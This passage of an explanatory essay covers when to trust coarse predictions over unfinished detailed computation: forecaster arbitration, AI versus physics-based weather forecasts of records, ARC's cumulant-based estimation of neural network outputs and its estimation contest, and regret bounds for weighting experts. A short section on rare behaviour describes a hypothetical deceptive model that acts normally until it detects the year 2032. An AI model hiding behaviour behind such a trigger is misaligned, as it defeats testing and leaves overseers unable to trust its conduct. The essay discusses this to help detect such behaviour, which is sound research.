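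The engineer's standard error can be wrong for the same reason. If her 20 storms are really two storms with ten slight variations each, she has about two pieces of evidence, and the plain standard error is close to 7 instead of 2.24. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that large simulations may contain many copies of one chaotic subsystem, so that thousands of results depend on a single unpredictable event.

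Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters on only some of their predictions. After it includes a prediction, it skips all others until the answer to that prediction arrives. In the coin example, it counts at most one prediction per coin, so the gamblers can't profit from a long block. It also ignores cases where the two forecasters nearly agree. It then follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is the best.

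The theorem concerns any series of questions on which some forecaster f on the list makes the best predictions that the available evidence allows. Write L for the error on the nth question of that series. Then

|L(EvOp) − L(f)| → 0 as n grows.

The agent doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster is best or on which questions. But the answers to all of these questions must eventually arrive, so the theorem doesn't cover runs that never finish. It also applies only if the list includes an optimal forecaster. If the best one available is good but not optimal, EvOp may not find it.

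Garrabrant and colleagues call their bounds on the time this takes very weak, and say the algorithm isn't practical. They proved the theorem for answers generated at random. Extending it to real computations would require a definition of "random enough" for forecasters with limited time, which they did not have. The lasting lesson is probably that an agent should ask how many independent surprises its finished runs contain, since there can be far fewer surprises than runs.

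### Predicting what someone would conclude after more thought

Human deliberation is another slow computation, and a person's first guess is a quick estimate of its result. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict slow judgments from many quick ones and a few slow ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people estimated whether, for instance, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and were allowed to search the web.

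Everyone gave a probability three times for each question. In the estimation task, they answered within 15 seconds, then could revise the answer during the next 60 and again during a final 180. The researchers then hid most of the slow answers from their learning programs. When they hid the most, only 3% of the person-question pairs in the training data included a slow answer.

The best program on the estimation task with all the data was a simple regression on other people's answers to the same question. Its mean squared error in predicting a slow judgment was 0.098 when it learned from all the slow answers in the training data, and 0.114 when the most slow answers were hidden. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. On the political statements, the regression's error was 0.123 with all the slow answers and 0.127 with the fewest, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

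The quick answers replaced most of the slow ones at a modest loss, but Evans and colleagues warn against making much of this. The slow judgments improved on the quick ones by less than the researchers had hoped, so the programs had little effect of deliberation to predict. The programs also could not reliably distinguish skilled people from lucky ones, and with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, they learned little from the wording of the questions. Ought, the research group that ran the study with Oxford researchers, lists the app for collecting judgments as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

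The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers hid slow answers at random. In practice, the questions without a slow answer would often be the ones nobody had the patience to think through.

### Weather outside the record

Weather forecasting tests on a much larger scale whether success on familiar cases carries over to unfamiliar ones. Physics-based programs solve equations for the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Newer programs are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Both are compared with the actual weather, so here a fine model's own errors count against it.

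In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution simulation of the European weather centre ECMWF. (The first version, circulated in 2025, was titled *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.) They searched 2020 for weather more extreme than any in the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the models' main training period, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

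Over all of 2020, the learned models mostly did better than HRES. Only Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature, and all three did better on wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, especially in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble going beyond their training data.

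Two replies argue that the comparison was unfair. A network that learns to minimise squared error will forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible course of the weather. Suppose temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 10, and a simulation predicts them with an independent error of 5. Multiplying its predicted departures from normal by 0.8 reduces the typical error to 4.5, because part of an extreme forecast is usually error. But on a day that turns out 30 degrees above normal, the original forecast has a typical error of 5 and the scaled forecast has one of 7.2. The two forecasts contain the same information, yet the scaled one looks worse on every record, and the gap grows with the size of the record.

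This could explain much of the pattern, but Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both *forecast* a record, whether or not one occurred. The moderated forecast in the example above would score better on that test, but HRES did, though on a much smaller set of events.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, removed the effect of moderation by converting each model's forecasts into probabilities in the way that best suited that model, so that two forecasts with the same information get the same score. They used the same three learned models and most of the same year, and found GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record levels. Their grid was six times coarser than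 Zhang and colleagues', which may explain some of the difference.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two newer learned models that produce a range of forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based system, which does the same. Three days ahead, the learned models scored 24% and 21% better at forecasting whether a heat record would occur in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models. Zhang and colleagues had expected these newer models to have similar trouble with records. The models apparently didn't for heat in 2022, but results for one variable in one year don't rule out trouble further from the training data.

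The result depends partly on which heat records you count. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 records, and only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models clearly did better when judged against one reconstruction, but the results against the other were mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%.

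They also included a version of the physics-based forecasts with a statistical correction based on data from 2018 and 2019, much as the engineer corrected her rule of thumb. The correction reduced the share of records beyond every forecast to between 9% and 16%, about as low as for the learned models. But it was based mostly on ordinary days, and it went too far on extreme ones. There were 148 records for every 100 that the uncorrected three-day forecasts implied, but only 72 for every 100 that the corrected ones implied.

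## Does knowing every weight of a neural network beat running it?

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a complete fine model of the network. Like the rules of chess, this model can't be inaccurate, because the network only does arithmetic on its input and those weights. Running the network once is also quick. A language model picks the next word of a sentence in a fraction of a second, while the engineer waited a day for each simulated storm.

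The slow part is finding out how the network behaves over all its inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 words. People therefore rely on coarse models of the network, usually a success rate measured on a sample of inputs, or a trend fitted to several such measurements. A success rate is a poor guide to rare failures. A network that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 random prompts without failing. If it then answers 100 million prompts a day, it will fail about 10,000 times a day. (The weights also contain no information about which prompts people will send, so an agent can still go wrong by assuming the wrong mix.)

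No known method can quickly extract such facts from the weights of every network. Many networks use the function max(z, 0), called *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(x + y − 1, 0) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. A network can combine these two operations to compute any logical formula. Determining whether any input makes the network output 1 then means determining whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a hard problem. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

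That result concerns exact answers for the worst possible network. Sampling avoids this limit by accepting some error. The average of N random runs has a squared error of about the variance of the output divided by N, however large the network is. To beat sampling, an agent that reads the weights would have to achieve a smaller error with the same amount of computation.

### The matching sampling principle

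An agent that can read a network's weights could try to deduce the average output from them, presuming that quantities are independent until it finds a connection between them. Such a deduction is a *heuristic argument*, a reasoned best guess that further considerations can overturn. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that has developed this approach, gave it a measurable goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An estimator receives a network's weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation is in a formal language and can't be much longer than the list of weights. The estimator may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and must achieve

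(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

Sampling would typically have this error with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator is compared with 10,000 runs. The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that every type of network has such an estimator and that every network of that type has a suitable explanation.

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, chosen at random, and asks for the average output given that input. The estimator has to do well on average over these choices, and a short explanation can't contain all the answers. In another version, an algorithm has to find the explanation by monitoring the network's training, in roughly the time training takes.

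The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC doesn't define formally. Loosely, it must deduce the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the inputs are the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. A mechanistic estimator should then return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. Treating the 100 inputs as a sample would give 1. ARC believes that if the network really does always output 1, there is a short explanation of this, and that the estimator will return 1 once it has that explanation.

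An estimate of 0.0001 is absurd as a guide to what to believe, since anyone who had seen 100 ones in a row would bet heavily on another. An agent that lacks a full explanation should also consider how the network has behaved so far, as the first view recommends. ARC's rule makes more sense as a test of explanations, because an estimator that could fall back on sampling could be accurate even when its explanation had gaps, and the test would miss them.

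#### Three conditions

The reward for having a good explanation can be enormous. In ARC's example, a detector examines a network's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability 10⁻⁶. If the structure of the network and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a reported catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

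Estimating this by waiting for the detector to report something would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Three million runs would probably expose that mistake, because they would include a few cases where all three conditions hold. A weaker connection would be harder to detect. If each of the other two conditions held one time in a thousand when the first did, the probability would be 10⁻¹², still a million times higher than the estimate, but three million runs would almost certainly look the same as if the conditions were independent. Only an argument from the network's structure can rule this out, so the estimate is no more reliable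 than that argument.

#### Why matching should be possible

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a network's average output can differ from the naive estimate in only two ways. Suppose a naive calculation predicts that half the outputs of a logical circuit with 100 input bits are 1, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which creates correlations. The explanation can include these correlations, and the estimator can correct for them without running the circuit.

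The other possibility is that only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% has no deeper reason, since a random circuit would often be that far from 50%. But an estimator that uses the fact that only ten bits matter can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

This example also illustrates why ARC expects only to match sampling in general. If there is time to check only 512 combinations, the estimator can count those and assume that the other 512 split evenly. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.2 for 512 random runs. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to explain.

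### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this idea on *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each layer holds n numbers, where n is the network's width. The network computes the next layer by multiplying these numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and applying ReLU to each result. The weights are drawn at random and given to the estimator. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate each output's average over these inputs.

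The method, *cumulant propagation*, summarizes the input distribution by its *cumulants* and works out how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The agent chooses the highest order, K, to track.

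Multiplying by the weights is the easy step. If the numbers in a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the weight matrix is W, the results have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Higher-order cumulants follow similar exact rules. ReLU is harder because the average of max(z, 0) depends on the whole distribution of z, and the agent knows only a few of that distribution's cumulants.

A tiny network with one input x shows what each order adds. Its first layer computes a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), each with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A neuron in the next layer computes max(a − b, 0). Since a − b = x, this neuron's output equals a, so its true average is also 0.399.

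An agent that tracks only means and variances treats a and b as independent. It gets a variance of 0.682 for a − b, assumes a normal distribution, and estimates the average at 0.329. But a and b are never both positive, so their covariance is −0.159. Including it raises the variance to 1, and the estimate becomes 0.399, which is exactly right.

Another neuron computes max(a + b, 0). Here a + b is the absolute value of x, so ReLU changes nothing and the true average is 0.798. The agent knows the right mean and variance, but a normal variable with that mean and variance is negative about 9% of the time. ReLU would remove those negative values, so the agent's estimate is 0.824, which is too high. The third cumulant, κ₃, measures how lopsided the distribution is, and it leads to the correction

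average ≈ G + κ₃G‴/6,

where G is the estimate for a normal variable and G‴ is its third derivative with respect to the mean. In this case κ₃ is 0.218 and G‴ is −0.605, so the estimate falls to 0.802.

Wide random networks suit this method well. Each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, so its total before ReLU is close to normally distributed, and the higher cumulants shrink as the width grows. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so a rough formula for it is good enough. A neuron's own variance does not shrink, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances more exactly. If K is odd, they also track a single number that summarises the next order. When they left out these two refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. ARC introduced the basic algorithm in 2022, and says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it found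 the new details only because it had set out to beat sampling.

The computation grows quickly with K. At width 256 there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting duplicates. Wu and colleagues found a factorised way to store the highest-order cumulants that gives the same answers with about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K, where n is the width.

### Where cumulants beat sampling

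Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width n grows. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the basic algorithm's time scales the same way. The factorised algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less, as long as ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². At width 256, sampling would need roughly 65,000 samples or more to reach an error that small.

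The theorems hold under fairly restrictive conditions. The weights must be independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n, and the error is averaged over such networks, so the theorems don't bound the error for any particular network. They also require the function applied after each layer to be a polynomial, which ReLU is not, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would remove this restriction.

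Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion random runs to establish the true averages. For the same amount of computation, the factorised versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the advantage was smaller and was clear only with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute this mostly to inefficient code.

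Depth causes trouble because each layer starts from the approximations of the one before. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most about

c × (L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. Their measurements roughly fit this. If the network is wide, each extra order divides the error by a large number. If it is narrow or very deep, the extra order gains little, and the growth in c can outweigh the gain. In narrow networks, adding third- or fourth-order cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse, much as a deeper search can make a chess program's choice worse. Sampling has neither problem, since its error does not grow with depth and more runs reliably reduce it.

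#### Events that sampling never sees

The method looks best on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a network with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

Suppose the true probability is 1 in 570,000. With 5,695 runs, there is a 99% chance of seeing no events, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise there is usually one event, and the estimate is 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error is ten times the true probability, so always guessing zero would be better. Cumulant propagation had a root-mean-square error of less than 30% at that probability. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million, below which no method did much better than guessing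 zero.

Some of this success comes from extrapolation rather than from reading the weights. One alternative used ordinary runs to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the number being tested, then used those to calculate the chance of exceeding 3. It came second, well ahead of counting events. An agent that cannot see the weights can therefore get part of the benefit by fitting a curve to common outcomes. Reading the weights helped by giving a more accurate third cumulant.

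Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training on random samples. Sampling errors differ at every training step and tend to cancel out, but the cumulant estimate contains no randomness, so it can err in the same direction each time. An estimate with a smaller error can therefore be worse for an agent that uses it many times.

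### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. According to AIcrowd, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, down to a minimum share. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said at the start that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

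In Phase 1, the first full round, the best methods tended instead to be variations of sampling, the organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. One entrant spent most of their effort on an analytic method and concluded, in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, that it was the wrong choice.

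Some teams with strong public scores chose their inputs carefully instead of drawing each one at random. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published write-ups, reports that several teams used a fixed set of 66,048 inputs spread very evenly over all directions. For one such entry, theory predicts a squared error about a third lower than with the same number of random inputs in opposite pairs. The entrant also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of that size with positive weights improves on this one by more than about 0.02%.

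Knowing the weights still helped. Many entries used them to find neurons that were always on or always off, which saved computation on each run. Team Puffi also built a new kind of cumulant method. jamesrahenry reports that it had 77% less error at the last layer than ARC's third-order version, but still nearly eight times as much as the evenly spread inputs. The team's best entry combined the two approaches. It estimated the averages at the ninth layer analytically, compared them with the averages from its sampled runs, and used the difference to correct the sampled averages at the last layer. This correction, a version of the control variates that helped the engineer with her storms, reduced the error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

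These figures come from the public part of the contest and the entrants' own tests, and jamesrahenry wrote the survey with the help of a language model. In the Phase 2 announcement, AIcrowd said it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on networks the entrants had not seen.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowers the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. But tracking third-order cumulants through a Phase 2 network would take about four times the compute budget, by the operation counts in their paper, so entrants need further shortcuts. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026 and has no final results as of early October.

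One Phase 2 entry shows that an agent with both kinds of estimate can combine them instead of choosing one. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes a program that gives a weight of 0.75 to an estimate from covariances and 0.25 to one from sampling. Their errors have a correlation of only 0.04, and the blend reduced the score by 25%. The inverse-variance rule predicts almost exactly this result if the errors are independent and the sampled estimate has three times the squared error of the covariance estimate.

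### Trained networks

These results are for networks with random weights, which do nothing useful. Training creates dependencies that low-order cumulants can miss. Let x and y be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let z = xy. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero. But z is 1 whenever x and y both are, so all three equal 1 a quarter of the time. An agent tracking only means and covariances would conclude that this happens an eighth of the time. With 20 such independent numbers and their product, the dependence appears only in a cumulant of order 21.

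A random network is unlikely to contain much of this, but training could produce it if it reduced the network's errors. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC is instead trying a method in which the explanation supplies facts about the network that would take the estimator too long to compute. Wu and colleagues suggest, as future work, splitting trained weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that the existing method could handle.

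ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, gives an idea of how much progress is still needed. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while language models have billions. When ARC published the collection in early 2026, it believed that it more or less fully understood one network with 32 parameters, but it had failed to understand one with 432 despite a lot of effort.

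#### Proofs about small transformers

A stricter approach is to prove facts about a network instead of estimating them. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in 2024 for small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by trying them all. Gross and colleagues wanted *compact proofs*, which use an understanding of how the network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy with far less computation. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees.

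The main obstacle was the many small errors that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. If there are 100 errors of at most 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total error of 1. An agent that presumes the errors are independent, with random signs, expects a total of about 0.1. A heuristic estimate can therefore be much tighter than a proven bound, but it has no guarantee and will be badly wrong if the errors are correlated.

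### Rare behaviour in language models

In a talk summarised in *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC gave an example of what sampling can miss. A deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in earlier years would miss the deceptive behaviour unless someone thought to try that date, and the behaviour would become common as soon as 2032 arrived.

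Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating such small probabilities in transformers with one to four layers. One group of methods fits a distribution to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The other, *importance sampling*, looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Suppose a search finds a set of prompts that makes up a millionth of all prompts and includes every prompt that produces the rare output. If one in a hundred prompts from this set produces it, the overall probability is 10⁻⁸, and a few thousand runs on prompts from the set are enough to estimate it. Both groups beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

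Importance sampling runs the network, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. But it uses the weights to work out which changes to a prompt make the output more likely. In this comparison, the weights were most useful for choosing which runs to make.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast a model's rare outputs using only samples of its behaviour. For each prompt in a set, they measured the probability that the model would respond harmfully, for example by helping to make a dangerous chemical. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts. They fitted a curve to this growth on a small set and extended it to larger ones. The forecasts held up for sets up to a thousand times larger.

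This is the kind of coarse model that supporters of the first view prefer, and it does not explain why the language model responds as it does. It works if the worst prompts in a large set are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in a small one. In Hilton's example they are not, so if no sampled prompt mentions 2032, the fitted curve will not reflect what happens then, even though the weights contain the trigger. For large models, this advantage of knowing the weights is still theoretical. Jones and colleagues tested their method on language models that people use, whereas the mechanistic estimates that beat sampling are for random networks.

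### Whether there is always an explanation to find

Wu and colleagues, who include ARC's founder Paul Christiano, conjecture that a mechanistic method can eventually do at least as well as any other estimation procedure, provided it also receives a record of how training or some other process selected the weights. Their intuition is that checking cases blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. They admit that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

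The conjecture needs the training record because weights can be unusual for no structural reason. Suppose a program generates a million random functions on ten bits and keeps the one whose average is furthest from a half. That average will be about 0.42 or 0.58, five standard deviations away, and the only explanation is that the function was selected from a million for being extreme. ARC accepts that the explanation given to the estimator would then be just a statement that the function is an unlucky one, which the estimator would have to use without any justification. So even on ARC's account, the agent sometimes needs to know where the weights came from as well as what they are.

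It is fair to object that nothing could refute the conjecture while "mechanistic" has no definition. If every known mechanistic method lost to sampling on some network, ARC could reply that a better explanation exists. But the narrower claims are testable. ARC predicted that deduction would work on wide random networks, and it did. Its expectation about the best algorithms for deeper networks has held up less well so far, although a few months of competition can't show what the best possible algorithm is.

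An explanation may also exist but take too long to find. The version of the principle that would matter in practice allows about as much computation for finding the explanation as for training the network. The successes so far are on random networks, where the explanation can be empty, so they provide no evidence about how hard it is to find one. The 432-parameter network in AlgZoo is a better test. It is small enough to run on millions of sampled inputs in a few minutes, but the people who most expect it to have an explanation have not yet found one.

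## Could any general rule say which level to trust?

Someone who has no explanation of how a network works still has to decide how much to trust a success rate estimated from samples, and an engineer with a half-finished simulation has to decide how much to trust her rule of thumb. Both could use an *arbitration rule*, a procedure that takes the coarse prediction, the unfinished fine computation and a computing budget, and returns how much to trust each source.

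It is easy to write a general rule for how much to trust each source, such as giving each half the weight or using inverse-variance weighting with guessed standard deviations. It is much harder to justify the degree of trust the rule produces. The agent wants one that is right for the case in front of it, not just on average or in the long run. It also wants the answer now, so applying the rule has to fit within its computing budget. A general rule would also have to work for any pair of models, without a separate study of each pair.

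Nobody has found a rule that does all this. Several theorems seem to show that no such rule can exist, but they depend on assumptions that an agent may be able to reject.

### A rule that always picks the wrong source

Suppose a rule must pick which of two sources to trust on each of a series of yes-or-no questions. One source always answers yes and the other always answers no. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes an adversary who works out which answer the rule will pick and makes the opposite answer true, so the rule is wrong every time. But exactly one source is wrong on each question, so over T questions the better source makes at most T/2 mistakes.

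For example, a rule might trust the source with the better record, and the coarse model if they are tied. The records start tied, so the rule picks the coarse model, but the fine estimate is right. The fine estimate is now ahead, so the rule picks it, but the coarse model is right. The records are tied again. If this pattern continues for ten questions, the rule will have been wrong ten times and each source five times.

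A rule for choosing which level to trust is a program, so someone could write a fine model that simulates the rule and then does the opposite. The rule would always be wrong about that model, so no such rule can work for every fine model. But this is a worst-case result. A bridge in a storm doesn't simulate the engineer's rule, so she has no reason to expect the rule to be wrong every time.

The argument also does not work against a rule that returns a degree of trust instead of picking a source. A rule that always answers 50% has a squared error of 1/4 on each question, whatever the adversary does, while each source in the example has an average squared error of 1/2.

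Even a rule that has to choose between sources does reasonably well if one of them is good. If the better of two sources makes 50 mistakes, the bounds in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* imply that a suitably tuned deterministic rule makes fewer than 124. A rule that chooses at random, with odds based on each source's record, makes at most about 62 on average.

### Questions with no fast answer

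As Zwirn pointed out, no algorithm can determine for every Life pattern whether it will eventually die out. It follows that no computable rule can always pick the right source when two disagree. Suppose one source always predicts that the pattern will die out and the other always predicts that it won't. A rule that always picked the right one would determine whether any given pattern dies out.

A budget rules out infallibility for many finite questions too. Suppose the question is whether a pattern has more than 100 live cells after 2^n steps, and the rule may use only n² steps. An infallible rule would answer the question within that budget, so it would be a fast substitute for the fine model, and the agent is using a coarse model because it has no such substitute. (Similarly, an estimator that gave the exact average output of every logical circuit would solve problems that are #P-hard,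 which hardly anyone expects a fast program to do.)

But the agent asked for a degree of trust, which can be reasonable even when the question is undecidable. Logical inductors assign sensible odds to such questions in the long run.

### No free lunch

According to the best-known versions of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, every method of learning from data does equally well on average over all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who tries to predict, three mornings in a row, whether the oatmeal will be tasty.

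Their count also works for two models. On each of three days, either the coarse model (C) or the fine estimate (F) does better, so there are eight possible histories. Consider a rule that starts with C and then follows whichever source did better the day before. It is right every day in one history (CCC), wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one (FCF). A rule that follows whichever source did worse the day before has the same counts, though for different histories, and so does every other rule. If the eight histories are equally likely, each rule is wrong half the time on average.

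An agent has little reason to grant that all histories are equally likely. If every history of 201 days is equally likely, an agent that has seen the coarse model do better 200 days in a row must still give it only an even chance of doing better the next day. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. David Wolpert, who proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems, had argued that the users of an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is the one who needs to justify the uniform distribution. They seem right, and Wolpert concedes much of this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, not as an assumption the theorems support.

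A weaker claim, which needs no distribution, is that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves versions of this for methods that predict a sequence of bits, which could be a record of which model did better each day. Some of the results show that every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first method fails. Others show that no method is best, because each has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in further cases.

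Belot also shows that failure is far more common than success, though the result is weaker for computable sequences. In the simplest version, a method succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one, but most of the sequences it fails on are not computable. If both sources are programs and a program generates the questions, the record of which source did better is computable. For computable methods and computable sequences, successes and failures are equally numerous, and failures are more common only in a technical sense that combines topology with computability.

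Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model expressing the user's assumptions about the problem. No such method works in every situation, but theory can show that it makes good use of whatever assumptions the user supplies.

The arbitration rule described at the start takes only a prediction, a partial run and a budget. It has no input for an assumption of this kind, so it can't be good in every situation. The no-free-lunch theorems do allow a rule that also takes a description of the sort of problem the agent faces. The degree of trust it returns would be justified relative to that description.

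One could try to use a preference for simple patterns as the fourth input in every case. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that, given this preference, some methods do better than others on average, and some have very good properties on all structured problems, though the latter are computable only in the limit. A program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, but it may never be able to tell that it has settled, so an agent with limited computing resources can't wait for confirmation that the answer is right.

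### What weighting can guarantee

If the answer to each question arrives before the next question, an agent can do nearly as well as the better of two sources without assuming anything about where the answers come from. Each source has a loss between 0 and 1 on every question, and both start with a weight of 1. After each question, the agent multiplies each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the constant η controls how fast it learns. For the next question, it picks a source at random, with probability proportional to the source's weight.

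A theorem from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, limits the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected total loss exceeds that of the best source. With N sources and T questions, the regret is at most

(ln N)/η + Tη/8.

The best choice of η makes this √(T ln N / 2). For two sources and 1,000 questions, that is about 19, with η about 0.075. A source then loses 7% of its weight each time it is completely wrong. If the coarse model's total loss is 10 lower than the fine estimate's, the coarse model gets 68% of the agent's trust.

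The agent can choose η this way only if it knows the number of questions in advance. If it doesn't, a learning rate that falls over time gives a bound of √(T ln N), about 26 in the example, as *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves.

For exactly two sources, Thomas Cover found the best possible strategy in 1967. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) explains how it works. The agent calculates in advance how much to trust the source that is behind, for every gap between the sources and every number of questions left. Its worst-case regret is half the average number of times a random walk passes through zero. This comes to about 13 for 1,000 questions, and no strategy has a noticeably lower worst case over a long series.

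The random choice matters if the agent has to commit to one answer. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that only randomised methods can then make the average regret per question shrink to zero, although randomising at best halves the number of mistakes. The adversary from the earlier example can know the weights but not which source the agent will draw.

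Unlike the guarantees of logical induction, these bounds hold for a finite number of questions, but they limit only the total regret. A regret of 19 over 1,000 storms may come entirely from the 19 storms that threaten the bridge. For a single question, the formula limits regret to 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 an agent can guarantee by tossing a coin.

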